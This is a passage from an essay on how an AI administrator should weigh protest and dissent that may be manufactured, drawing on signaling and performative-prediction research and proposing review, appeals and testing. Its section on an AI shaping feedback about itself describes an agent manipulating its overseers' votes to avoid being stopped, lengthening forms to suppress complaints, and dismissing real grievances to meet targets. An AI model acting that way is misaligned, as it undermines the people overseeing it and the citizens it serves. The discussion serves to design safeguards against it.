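The best β is only slightly lower than before, but keeping to it now saves 0.10 instead of 0.03. Frankel and Kartik prove that the advantage can be far larger. In an extreme case with a correlation close to −1, re-estimation is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best fixed rule gets almost everything right.

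The advice to hold back has one exception. If exaggeration is slight and the correlation is negative, the best β can exceed 1, because the administrator has to scale the observed differences back up to their real size. At a correlation of −0.5, this happens when k is below 0.25.

### Keeping to the rule

If an administrator adopts the optimal response, β = 0.59, an audit after a year would show that each extra dollar of observed dissent stood for 74 cents of real grievance. The system would appear to be under-responding, and a conscientious engineer might propose raising β.

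Raising β to 0.74 would reduce the loss from 0.29 to 0.26 until the districts noticed the change. Once they had adjusted, the loss would be 0.37, and further rounds of re-estimation would bring it to 0.32, still above the original 0.29. **Dissent looks reliable enough to deserve more weight only because the administrator has refused to give it more.** Ball describes the same problem. When the decision-maker becomes less sensitive to people's signals, people distort them less, so the signals become more informative and the decision-maker wants to become more sensitive again.

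The administrator therefore needs to commit to a rule in advance and keep to it even when the evidence it receives would favor another response. A system that keeps retraining on recent data makes no such commitment, so it drifts toward the re-estimation point even if nobody proposes changing the rule.

It may not settle there. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave the first general conditions under which repeated retraining settles when people adapt to the rule. Roughly, a change in the rule must not change the data too much, which in the toll example means k has to be below 2. When k is 3, β ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. At 0.87 everyone exaggerates, which makes the data almost worthless, so the administrator lowers β to 0.13. Hardly anyone exaggerates then, so the data look excellent and the administrator raises β again. The loss alternates between 5.2 and 0.76, so every other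 year it is about five times what it would be if the administrator ignored dissent.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) found similar swings in a model of yes-or-no decisions when some people respond to the rule and others don't, which is true of any real crowd.

One remedy is to make retraining more cautious. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) proved that naive retraining can settle on a rule much worse than the best one, even in simple problems. They also showed that if each round uses the same limited amount of new data, random errors keep the rule from fully settling. Adding a penalty that restrains the rule can correct both problems.

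The same remedy works for the toll. Suppose at each audit the administrator chooses the β that minimizes its squared error plus λβ², where λ is a penalty it fixes beforehand. With λ = 0.35 when k is 1, or λ = 1 when k is 3, retraining stops swinging and settles at the optimum. But the designer has to know k to choose λ. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that their penalty also depends on features of the problem that a designer would have to estimate.

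Updating the rule slowly is another form of commitment. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites ride-hailing drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen. The algorithm reacted so quickly that drivers could plan around it. The paper shows that a system that updates much faster than people adapt ends up following them, while people adapt to a system that updates much more slowly than they do.

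An administrator that revised β every two years could still answer a protest the same day, using the current β. But revising it slowly isn't always better. Zrnic and colleagues found that, in one standard kind of prediction problem, both sides did better when the people led and the system followed.

The designer can also keep some of the evidence from the administrator. In Ball's model, a separate body sees all the evidence and gives the decision-maker only a single score. For the toll, an independent office could combine letters, petitions and testimony at hearings into such a score. It would give less weight to the kinds of dissent that some groups can inflate much more than others, and more weight to the rest, so that the score was right on average. If the office gave letters less weight, the administrator couldn't undo that, because it wouldn't know how much of the score came from letters.

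This is only partial commitment, since the administrator can still respond to the score in any way. It also requires several kinds of evidence, because if the office received only letters and scaled them down, the administrator could scale them back up. For decisions between two options, such as keeping or scrapping a toll, *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) found that in many situations, limiting what the decision-maker can observe works as well as full commitment.

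### Does holding back betray the people who protest?

Under the optimal rule, the administrator gives some people less than it believes they deserve. For example, a district with an average organizer might deserve a $4 toll cut. At β = 0.59, the administrator's best estimate from the dissent is that the district deserves a $3.74 cut, but it gives only $3.59. When an administrator that relies on inference deliberately discounts evidence it believes, it takes a small step toward disabling its own off switch.

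But the administrator has that evidence only because of the discount. At a higher β, the district's neighbors would exaggerate more, and the district's dissent would be weaker evidence of how badly the toll hurt it. The table compares the cuts that four districts would receive when k is 1 and the average district deserves $3. Strong and weak organizers are one standard deviation above and below the average, respectively.

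| District | Deserves | β = 1 | β = 0.68 | β = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grievance, strong organizer | $3.00 | $4.00 | $3.47 | $3.35 |
| Average grievance, weak organizer | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.53 | $2.65 |
| Severe grievance, average organizer | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.68 | $3.59 |
| Severe grievance, weak organizer | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.22 | $3.24 |

Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 helps both districts with weak organizers, although the badly affected one gains only two cents. It also moves the overpaid district closer to what it deserves. But the district with a severe grievance and an average organizer loses nine cents, and the argument includes no compensation for that loss. The reply therefore shows that holding back reduces the average error and helps the groups least able to make themselves heard, but not that it is fair to everyone.

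An administrator that found protest tiresome could use the argument for holding back as an excuse to stop listening. It could claim that groups exaggerate very unevenly and set β close to zero. The formula at least makes this claim testable. A β of 0.1 is right only if k is about 21, which means that under full response, exaggeration would vary 21 times as much as real grievances do. Whoever sets β should have to publish the k behind it, and it would be safer if someone other than the administrator chose both numbers.

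Commitment can also make an institution address more grievances. *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) models an organization that finds grievances burdensome to address but fears retaliation from outsiders who suspect it of dismissing valid ones. Without commitment, it dismisses every grievance. If it can commit to a policy in advance, it addresses some of the valid ones, provided valid grievances are neither too rare nor too common. A published β protects protesters in a similar way, because the administrator can't lower it when a particular protest becomes inconvenient.

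### Groups that protest for years

The toll model treats each decision separately, but a trade association may deal with the same administrator for decades. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of relationship, mainly through the example of an investor who watches a startup's performance reports and decides when to withdraw. The startup knows whether its business is viable, and an unviable one can pay to make its reports look better.

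The protest equivalent might be a district that keeps a toll exemption for as long as the administrator believes its hardship is real. A district in real hardship complains at a rate that varies randomly around a steady average. A district without real hardship can imitate this pattern, but only by spending money on organizing. The administrator occasionally gets a chance to end the exemption.

A district that cares little about the future never pretends. A more patient district doesn't pretend while its reputation is safe. It starts when the administrator begins to doubt it, and tries hardest when the administrator is about to end its exemption. If the administrator has opportunities to end the exemption often enough, complaints can rise just before it does so. Ekmekci and colleagues point to companies such as Theranos and Luckin Coffee, which reported spectacular results shortly before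 they collapsed. An administrator should therefore be careful about treating a late surge of complaints as confirmation.

Clearer signals can leave the administrator worse off if it can act often. A district that stopped pretending would soon lose its exemption, so districts pretend nearly all the time. As the random noise in the complaints disappears, the administrator ends up doing no better than it would with no information. Being able to decide faster can hurt it for the same reason. If the administrator can act only rarely, clearer signals help, and when almost no noise remains, they reveal almost immediately which districts are pretending.

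If the administrator and the district both become extremely patient, at comparable rates, the administrator's payoff again approaches what it would get with no information. The administrator may still learn something from the complaints, but never enough to change its decision. It can't promise not to use future evidence against the district, so the district always has a reason to keep pretending.

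How much the administrator learns about a district's real objections depends on which side can wait longer. If the administrator becomes far more patient than the district, it learns almost everything, because it can wait until the district reveals them. Residents who come together over one toll will probably give up before a city government does. A utility company may not, so the administrator could learn little from dealing with a professional lobby, even over many years.

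Ekmekci and colleagues suggest deadlines, grace periods, further screening or very large fines as ways to avoid this problem. The city could guarantee the exemption for two years regardless of complaints, then review it once. The result also assumes that the administrator has only the reports to rely on, so an administrator that could check the hardship directly would do better.

### What the models leave out

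The formula for β requires an estimate of k, and underestimating k is worse than overestimating it. If the administrator believes that k is 1 when it is really 3, it sets β to 0.59 instead of 0.33, and its loss is 1.26, which is worse than if it had ignored dissent. If it believes that k is 3 when it is really 1, its loss is 0.46 instead of 0.29. An administrator that doesn't know how unevenly groups exaggerate should therefore start with a low β and raise it as it learns. Field trials can help narrow the range of plausible values for k by measuring what people have to give up to exaggerate.

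That advice depends on the model's definition of loss, which treats giving a district a dollar too much as equally bad as giving it a dollar too little. This is reasonable for a toll but not for a chemical leak, where missing a real leak can kill people, while a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. For harms like that, the administrator should use dissent to trigger an inspection. The trigger can be very sensitive to complaints without making the final decision equally sensitive.

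Frankel and Kartik's administrator also cares only about the true grievance. Some would say that the ability to mobilize people matters in itself, perhaps because it shows commitment. Frankel and Kartik find that a decision-maker who gives this ability enough weight should respond *more* strongly than the re-estimation point. When the two traits are uncorrelated and m is 1, this happens above a weight of about 38%. An administrator with a target for reducing visible unrest would give the ability that much weight, because it would care a great deal about who can cause unrest.

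The model also assumes that groups exaggerate only to influence this one decision. Real protesters also want to impress newspapers, donors and courts. Frankel and Kartik showed in earlier work that adding observers can make a signal less informative for those already watching. If most of a campaign's exaggeration is for the press, lowering β will do little to discourage it.

These models also usually assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found this assumption brittle and got more stable results by assuming that people respond with some error. The direction of the advice is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 0.59.

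The most serious omission in Frankel and Kartik's model is the effort it takes to express genuine dissent. Every district expresses its full grievance whatever β is, and only the exaggeration responds to incentives. Real people have to give up an evening to attend a hearing, and many won't if they expect it to make no difference.

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) take this into account in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*. In their model, citizens who each know something about a policy decide whether to join a protest, and a policymaker changes the policy if turnout passes a threshold. An unpredictable number of activists come regardless of what they know. When few informed citizens take part, turnout depends mostly on the activists, so the policymaker is unlikely to react to it. Each informed citizen then has less reason to come, and as they stay away, turnout becomes even less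 informative.

This feedback can make protests suddenly stop being informative. As the number of activists becomes harder to predict, a protest remains informative up to a threshold, beyond which informed citizens no longer base their decision to attend on what they know. The same can happen if the policymaker requires too much evidence before changing its mind. Manufactured protest makes the number of activists harder to predict, and an administrator that responds by holding back could end up requiring too much evidence.

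Ekmekci and Lauermann's model supports the earlier point that a protest is more believable when taking part is difficult. But that difficulty also makes a fall in dissent hard to interpret. If dissent falls after the administrator lowers β, the districts may have stopped exaggerating, or the people with real grievances may have stopped coming. Turnout would fall in both cases, so the administrator would have to ask the people who stayed at home.

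## Protect real grievances from being dismissed as fake

People with real grievances may also stay at home because the administrator dismissed them the last time they complained. Every safeguard against manufactured protest can cause false dismissals. People without documents, money, time or allies are likely to suffer most of these dismissals, because their complaints look most like fake ones. For example, a homeless man may complain from a borrowed phone, under a name that matches no register, and in the same words as ten other people a charity worker helped that morning.

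Small disadvantages at each step also multiply. In this hypothetical comparison, each figure is the share of genuine complaints that pass a step, out of those that reached it.

| Step | Homeowners with a residents' association | Recent refugees in temporary housing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 99% | 80% |
| Check for AI writing and copied text | 98% | 90% |
| Reply to a follow-up letter | 90% | 60% |
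| Evidence of the harm | 90% | 50% |
| All four | 79% | 22% |

Together, the four steps reject 78% of the refugees' complaints, though no single step rejects more than half. An engineer who examined one step at a time might approve all four, so the designer should check how many genuine complaints from each group pass the whole process.

### Why false dismissals are hard to notice

Dismissing a real protest as fake is a harder mistake to detect than giving in to a fake one. When a fake protest changes policy, anyone who loses by the change has a reason to expose it. But if the administrator dismisses a real protest about brown tap water, the water stays brown, and the only trace is a database entry that lists the complaint as part of a coordinated campaign.

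Recording a real complaint as fake can cause more mistakes. An administrator that trains its next detector on its own past decisions will use the wrongly dismissed complaints as examples of fakery. The new detector's measured accuracy may even improve, because the old mistakes count as correct answers.

People whose complaints the administrator dismisses may also stop complaining. Suppose a benefits office underpays the same 1,000 people every year and corrects the payment only for those whose complaints the administrator accepts. Everyone complains in the first year. The administrator wrongly dismisses 40% of complaints each year, and half of the people it dismisses never complain again. The office then receives 800 complaints in the second year, 640 in the third and 512 in the fourth. The office would seem to be improving to anyone who looked only at the complaint figures, which have almost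 halved, but it still underpays 1,000 people a year.

Existing consultations give people little encouragement to try again. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how three governments asked the public about AI policy. The United States received 326 comments, Australia 510 and Colombia 73. In each country, far fewer than 1% of people took part. Officials did not appear responsive to the comments and created no feedback loop with the people who sent them. Aaronson and Moreno blame the low numbers partly on poor publicity, so the numbers aren't evidence that people had given up. But the group that takes part can be narrow from the start. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 comments came from academia and only three from civil society organizations. Wrongly dismissing those three as fake would have removed civil society organizations from the results entirely.

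### "Paid protesters"

The target of a protest can try to discredit it by saying that somebody paid the protesters. Hired crowds exist, so the charge is plausible even without evidence. President Donald Trump made this charge repeatedly before the November 2026 US midterm elections.

In early October, Trump shared photographs of a lone woman protesting against his building projects in Washington. "How much is she being paid, and by whom?" he asked. Raw Story's *Trump singles out lone protester with baseless accusation* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence. He said he was suspicious because she protested at all of his developments. A hired protester might do that, but so might someone who strongly disliked the developments.

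At least a dozen demonstrators interrupted Trump's rally in San Antonio on October 7 (ABC News, *Trump interrupted by protesters as he fights to rally Texas voters*, 2026). The sheriff reported that 18 protesters were escorted out (Kirkpatrick, *Sheriff reports 18 protesters escorted out of Trump's San Antonio rally*, 2026). Trump said that "enemies of our nation" were paying the protesters (Political Wire, *Trump Blames ‘Paid Protesters’ for Disruptions*, 2026).

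Later that month, Trump said that Democrats were paying protesters $250, adding, "we found out." Social media posts linked his remark to a woman's removal from a Michigan rally but offered no proof that anyone had paid her, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Accuses Democrats of Paying Protesters $250 as Woman Is Removed* (2026). On November 1, in Salina, Kansas, he alleged that George Soros had paid hecklers $250 each, again without evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Claims Soros Paid Kansas Rally Hecklers $250, Mocks Their 'Weak Voices'* (2026). Different people could have paid different protesters, but each claim would need its own evidence.

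The conservative outlet Blaze Media argued that Trump "may be right." Roberts (2026), in *Anti-Trump protesters are raking in cash after disrupting rallies*, reports that at least two protesters had raised money through crowdfunding and two others were Democratic candidates for state legislatures. Some protesters had ties to Indivisible, which has accepted more than $7.6 million from Soros's Open Society Foundations since 2017.

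None of this shows that anyone hired the hecklers. Donations that arrive after a protest don't prove that somebody paid for it, although the hope of donations could encourage the next one. The candidates had a motive to seek publicity, but they may well have meant what they shouted. The grants are a reason to ask whether Indivisible organized any of the protests. If it did, that would be relevant to how independent the protesters were, but not to whether they were sincere.

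*They Heckled Trump. They Got Attacked. They Don’t Regret a Thing* (Jager, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, gives a more sympathetic account. Its interviewees had suffered physical attacks at the rallies. Accepting that risk is some evidence of conviction, but a hired heckler might accept it too.

There was good evidence of hired protest in the New Orleans power plant case, because actors told a reporter that they had been paid to attend and how much. An administrator should have similar evidence before it treats a crowd as hired. It shouldn't expect protesters to prove that nobody paid them, because they can't.

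The administrator should also consider how often the accuser makes the charge. Suppose 10% of protests are hired, and an official makes the charge against 90% of hired protests and 85% of genuine ones. The charge then raises the probability that a protest is hired from 10% to only 10.5%.

### Investigate before deciding

If the administrator treats a protest as a reason to investigate, the grievance only has to be plausible enough to be worth checking. The administrator doesn't have to settle how many of the protesters are real before it responds, as it would if it treated the protest as a vote.

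Suppose a grievance has a 10% chance of being genuine. Remedying a genuine grievance has a value of 50, a needless policy change has a value of −20, and an inquiry has a value of −2. Changing policy at once has an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so an administrator that had to decide immediately would ignore the grievance.

An inquiry that gives the right answer 90% of the time supports the claim in 18% of all cases, 9% because the grievance is genuine and 9% by mistake. A claim that the inquiry supports therefore has a 50% chance of being genuine, so changing policy has an expected benefit of 25 and an expected cost of 10, for a net gain of 15. The inquiry is worth 0.18 × 15 = 2.7, slightly more than its cost.

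| Response | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| Ignore the grievance | 0 |
| Change policy at once | −13 |
| Investigate, and change policy if the inquiry supports the claim | +0.7 |

With these figures, an inquiry is the best response when the chance that a grievance is genuine is between about 8.5% and 70%. If the administrator couldn't hold inquiries, it would ignore every grievance with less than a 29% chance of being genuine and act on the rest. Inquiries therefore give a hearing to people whose grievances look doubtful and protect everyone else from hasty changes.

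But in the example, the inquiry is worth its cost only if it is right more than 87% of the time, and it may be less accurate for people whose lives leave few records. If it recognized only 60% of the refugees' genuine grievances, its value would fall to 1.2, and an administrator that strictly compared value with cost would refuse to hold it. That would penalize the refugees for their lack of paperwork. It would be better to pay for a more thorough inquiry when the possible harm is severe. If remedying the grievance were worth 100 instead of 50, even the less accurate inquiry would be worth 4.2.

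Fake complaints could also make inquiries seem pointless. If 10 of every 100 complaints are genuine, an organizer who added 18 fakes to every 100 would push the genuine share below 8.5%. The best defense is to open one inquiry per claim rather than one per message. Twenty thousand letters about the same brown water would then need only one inquiry, so an organizer would have to invent many different plausible grievances to exhaust the budget.

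Investigating first makes fake protest less profitable, but not worthless. Suppose the company with $100 million at stake would be certain to get a policy withdrawn if the administrator simply obeyed protests. If an inquiry wrongly supports the company's false complaint 10% of the time, the protest is still worth up to $10 million. Requiring a second inquiry to agree, with independent errors, would cut that to $1 million. It would also reduce the share of genuine grievances that succeed from 90% to 81%, so it makes most sense when a mistaken change would be expensive or hard to reverse.

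### When a fake campaign carries a true complaint

Suppose a plumbing contractor wants the city to replace its water pipes. The contractor buys 20,000 copied names and sends a complaint about brown water under each one. The administrator discovers the forgery, but it also runs the taps and finds that the water is brown.

The administrator should replace the pipes. The households with brown water didn't forge any names, and they need clean water no matter who complained. The forged names should not count as votes or testimony, but the tap water sample doesn't depend on them.

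Replacing the pipes can reward the contractor who forged the complaints. If contractors learn that fake complaints lead to pipe contracts, they will send more of them. The administrator can often replace the pipes without creating this incentive. It can ban the contractor from bidding for the work, which reduces the contractor's gain (G), and impose a fine, which raises the expected penalty (L).

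If a company fakes a protest against a rule that really is harmful, the administrator cannot remove the rule without also helping the company. A fine is then the only deterrent, and the net neutrality case showed that fines may arrive years later and fall on contractors. To fix real grievances, the administrator would have to accept that some forgers will benefit.

Refusing to act would be worse, because a factory polluting the water could get its neighbors' real complaint thrown out by sending clumsy forgeries in their names. The administrator would also leave a known harm in place to punish a forger who may not be suffering from it.

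Discovering a forgery can still justify changing how the administrator investigates. If forged campaigns are right only 5% of the time, the inquiry in the earlier example is no longer worth its cost of 2, but an equally accurate check is worth doing if it costs less than 0.35. Running a tap would probably qualify, while a six-month public hearing would not.

The designer can also give people with true complaints much less reason to forge letters by making it easy to start an inquiry. If 30 honest letters are enough to get the water tested, people with a true complaint don't need to forge 20,000. This would lead to more inquiries, so it works best when the first check is cheap.

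### The administrator as judge of its own critics

An administrator that decides which protests are real also decides which evidence of its own mistakes to accept. Officials in that position may want to protect their careers or pride. An AI system might have neither, but it could still have a goal that dismissing real grievances would help it meet, such as a target for reducing complaints.

Even an administrator whose only goal was accuracy could reason circularly. In the original worked example, an organizer stages crowds in half the cases where no protest would have occurred. The probability that a protest was staged then depends on how confident the administrator is in its policy.

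| Administrator's initial estimate that the policy is harmful | Chance that a protest against it is staged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 78% |

If the policy is probably harmless, genuine anger about it is less likely, so the administrator can reasonably consider a protest against it more likely to be staged. But if it discards the protest as staged and later cites the lack of genuine protest as evidence that the policy is harmless, it is using its confidence in the policy to increase that confidence. Protests could then never correct its view of the policy.

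Whoever judges whether a protest is genuine should look only at evidence about the protest, such as payments, stolen names and what the people named say when asked. The administrator should factor in its own opinion of the policy only once, when it combines that finding with everything else it knows.

### An AI that shapes the feedback on itself

The administrator could also influence what people say about it. Chandra and colleagues, who proposed letting people spend tokens for or against an AI agent, treat this as the central unsolved problem in their scheme. A capable agent could persuade the people who govern it, manufacture support among them or behave well only when it mattered for its reputation. They point out that ordinary public projects, such as bridges, don't have this problem because they can't try to influence decisions about their own funding.

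A small change in opinion could be enough to keep the agent running. Under their square-root formula, five supporters who spend 4 tokens each count for 100, and nine objectors who spend 1 token each count for 81. If the agent needs a lead of 20 to keep running, its lead of 19 means it has to stop. But if it persuades one objector not to vote, the other eight count for only 64, and it keeps running.

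Chandra and colleagues would call a scheme robust to manipulation of a given size if no manipulation up to that size could change the decision. They leave open which schemes, if any, have this property.

An administrator with governing powers could exert this kind of influence in many ways. It could lengthen the complaint form, announce unpopular decisions during a holiday, or quickly fix the problems of people who were likely to organize. If its designers rewarded it for reducing complaints, it might learn to use longer forms without any plan to deceive anyone.

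The scheme includes some protections. The agent has no tokens of its own, and the people who operate it are separate from those who govern it. Compensation depends on verified outcomes rather than on what people say about the agent, and anyone can challenge a finding of harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. A decision to stop the agent leads to a pause and a review with due process, which makes a sudden wave of fake objections less effective.

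For the administrator, this would mean judging its water policy by water tests rather than satisfaction scores, and letting another body run the complaint system. Chandra and colleagues say that their protections limit the problem without solving it. The protections are weakest where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed. When less can be verified, the decision depends more on opinion, and the agent gains more by manipulating that opinion. The humiliating searches at the benefits office would be a hard case.

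The scheme also pays compensation only to people who suffered verified harm and spent tokens against the agent. This discourages false claims, but a harmed person who was too frightened to object or couldn't pass the identity check would get nothing. An administrator should compensate everyone it finds to have been harmed.

### Independent review

The most direct way to address the conflict of interest is to have someone other than the administrator review dismissals. The reviewer needs access to the original complaints, a budget that the administrator can't cut, and the power to reopen a case. It should also choose which dismissals to examine, because the administrator could otherwise submit only the clear-cut ones.

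The reviewer's mistakes should also differ from the administrator's. Suppose the administrator wrongly dismisses 10% of genuine grievances. If the reviewer examined every dismissal and missed 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of genuine grievances would remain dismissed. But if the reviewer used the same AI model as the administrator and repeated 90% of its mistakes, 9% would remain dismissed. Even systems from different companies might share training data and make the same mistakes, so people should review at least some of the dismissals.

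A reviewer who is independent of the administrator may still be influenced by others. A company that couldn't fool the administrator might lobby the reviewer instead, or get a friendly candidate appointed. Rotating reviewers and publishing their decisions would make this harder.

### Published reasons

When the administrator dismisses a protest, it should publish what the protesters claimed, how it checked the claim, what it found and what evidence would change its decision. If it thinks the campaign was fake, it should say so separately and still answer the claim, so that a finding about fake names on a petition about water, for example, doesn't replace a finding about the water itself.

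The three governments that Aaronson and Moreno studied all published comments, but publishing comments doesn't guarantee that anyone answers them. Their study uses a standard scale of public participation in which governments that *involve* people, a step beyond consulting them, promise to tell them how their views influenced the decision. An AI administrator could do this much more cheaply than human officials, even for 20,000 letters. But it could also write a persuasive explanation for any decision, including a bad one, so its explanations should cite evidence that other people can check.

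Publishing reasons can also help forgers. If the administrator revealed that it had caught a campaign because the letters arrived exactly 40 seconds apart, the next campaign would vary the timing. It could give such details only to the reviewer, but the people it accuses still need to know enough to respond. Somebody who is told only that their letter showed "signs of coordination" has little to respond to, but if they learn that 300 other letters had the same wording, they can explain that their tenants' association supplied the text.

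### Appeals

Appeals let people correct mistakes that nobody else has noticed, but many of those who most need to appeal won't. Suppose the administrator wrongly dismisses 500 complaints from people with a lawyer or an association to help them, and another 500 from people without one. If 40% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the administrator corrects 200 mistakes in the first group and 25 in the second. Appeals then make the system more accurate overall but also more unequal, because 300 wrongful dismissals remain in the first group and 475 in the second.

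Allowing unions, charities and neighbors to appeal on somebody's behalf would narrow the gap. Reviewing a random sample of dismissals without waiting for anyone to ask, with extra cases from groups that rarely appeal, would also help. If the reviewer finds the same mistake many times, the administrator should reopen every similar case, including those outside the sample.

Organizers will appeal too, and AI can write their appeals with little effort. Charging a fee would discourage people with real grievances who can't afford it. It would be fairer to allow only one appeal per claim and let anybody join it and add evidence. An appeal against an eviction is of little use after the family has left. If enforcing a decision during an appeal would cause irreversible harm, the administrator should suspend the decision until the appeal is over, unless the suspension would put people in danger.

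### A channel that does not require identification

Some people can't prove who they are or are afraid to. Aaronson and Moreno studied a US consultation on AI models with openly available weights, in which 81 of the 241 individual commenters were anonymous. Ignoring them would have removed a third of the individual comments and could have changed the apparent balance of opinion, because the anonymous commenters strongly favored open-source AI.

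An administrator can accept such comments without counting them as votes. If a complaint names a checkable street, date or office, the administrator can open an inquiry no matter who sent it. It could give the sender a reference number to follow the case and add evidence anonymously. A report of brown water on a particular street is worth checking even if it comes from a fake account, because a test will show whether it is true.

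An open channel will attract large numbers of fake complaints. Suppose the administrator receives 100 genuine complaints and 10,000 fake ones, all about different problems, and can investigate 50. If it chose at random, it would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one genuine complaint. It would need a quick way to sort them first, such as checking whether the street exists or whether the office was open that day, but an organizer with a good AI model could get those details right.

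The administrator should also seek out grievances. Outreach workers could visit randomly chosen shelters, clinics and housing blocks and ask people what is wrong. Organizers wouldn't know where the workers were going, and people wouldn't need a phone, a passport or good written English to take part. The workers should come from an organization that doesn't share names with the government, since a recent refugee may have good reason to avoid officials. This would reach only a small share of the people who need it, and some of those it reached would still prefer not to talk.

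## Test the system before and after it is used

An administrator with every safeguard described so far could still change policy in response to a manufactured protest, or leave policy unchanged in response to a genuine grievance. The designer has to measure both failures in the same version of the system, because either one is easy to fix by making the other worse.

A single accuracy figure can hide a system's failure to tell fake campaigns from genuine grievances. Suppose a test contains 90 fake campaigns and 10 genuine grievances. A system that ignores everybody is right 90% of the time. A much better system that resists 80 of the fakes and acts on nine of the genuine grievances is right only 89% of the time. If the test instead contained 90 genuine grievances and 10 fakes, a system that obeys everybody would score 90%. The designer should therefore report separately how often the system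 acts on fake campaigns and how often it ignores genuine grievances.

The test also needs cases where a real harm and a fake campaign occur together, as when the contractor forged letters about water that really was brown.

| | No campaign | Manufactured campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No real harm | Policy should stay as it is | If policy changes, the system was fooled |
| Real harm | If policy stays the same, the system was deaf | If policy stays the same, the campaign drowned out or discredited the grievance |

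Suspicion of manipulation can lead a system to ignore genuine information even when nobody is manipulating it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on the prices in a betting market. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and they chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation, even when there was none. A designer can test the administrator for the same problem by warning it of an attack that never comes, then checking whether it still responds to genuine complaints.

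### Pay people to beat the rule

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide how much to lend, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recreated these incentives in a field experiment (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). It was apparently the first to test a manipulation-resistant rule on people with a real reason to manipulate it.

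The 1,557 participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to the Busara Center, a research center in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including how often they called and texted. Every week the app gave each participant a randomly chosen "challenge."

In control weeks, participants earned the same amount whatever they did, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks the app paid them to change one behavior, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. Comparing the two showed how easily people could change each behavior. In the model that Björkegren and colleagues fitted to the data,

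change in behavior = β / c

where β is what the rule pays for one more action and c is how quickly the cost of extra actions rises. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of 0.4 cents per action would therefore produce about 11 extra texts a week from an ordinary participant, but less than one extra call. People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

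In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded them for seeming to have other characteristics, such as intelligence. Björkegren and colleagues compared two kinds of rule for making these guesses, each using at most three behaviors. For the standard rule, they assumed that people would keep behaving as they had in control weeks. For the robust rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond, and chose the weights that would work best after that response. When guessing income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

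Some participants knew only what the app was designed to guess. Others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over eight characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with nothing to gain | $3.66 | $3.74 |
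| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% smaller, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Its 2% advantage when the rule was secret could easily be due to chance, as could its 5% advantage for income alone when the rule was public. The robust rule also did slightly worse in the control weeks, so it would be a poor choice if nobody manipulated anything.

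An administrator's designer could use the same method in a mock consultation. Each volunteer would receive an invented grievance of known severity and earn money for making it seem worse. Some could write letters, some could recruit friends, and some could testify at a hearing. If paying volunteers $10 made grievances seem much worse in letters but hardly any worse in testimony, the administrator should give letters less weight. The volunteers should include professional organizers, because the administrator needs to know how much people differ in their ability to exaggerate, and they should be free to share tricks. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, describes holding focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behavior, then discussing such methods with every participant.

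Most people protest about a policy only once, whereas the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks, but this difference may not matter much. In the study's 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated the costs using only one incentivized week per person, averaged over many random draws, and got nearly the same results. Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper but less reliable. When 171 people predicted how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, the correlation between their estimates and the measured costs was only 0.30.

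Other differences matter more. Participants enrolled in person, so nobody could invent 20,000 phone owners. They could gain at most about $10 a week, and no company was directing them. The researchers could also check each guess against what they already knew about the participant, but an administrator can't learn from a baseline survey how much a toll hurts a district. The experiment therefore supports measuring how hard each signal is to fake and giving less weight to the easy ones, but its 11% improvement isn't a forecast for protest. It also couldn't show whether a robust rule would discourage people with real grievances, because its participants had none.

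### Follow genuine complaints through the system

To test whether the system ignores true complaints, the designer needs complaints that are known to be true. These can come from old cases, such as complaints about brown water that a laboratory later confirmed. Testers can rewrite each complaint as a lawyer's letter, a template from a tenants' association, and a misspelled message from a borrowed phone. They can also vary the number of households that send it, using one, 30 or 300.

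The testers then send each version through the whole system and record where it stops. It might fail the identity check, the AI reader might miss its main claim, or the inquiry might open too late to help. How polished a version is should not affect the result, because the water is equally brown in every version. The number of affected households can reasonably affect it, since 300 households are a bigger problem than one, but a single household should still get its tap tested.

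If 80% of the lawyer's letters led to a remedy and only 60% of the borrowed-phone messages did, the testers would need to send about 80 of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the gap. They should also send false complaints with the same range of polish, because otherwise the designer could pass the test by making the system believe everyone.

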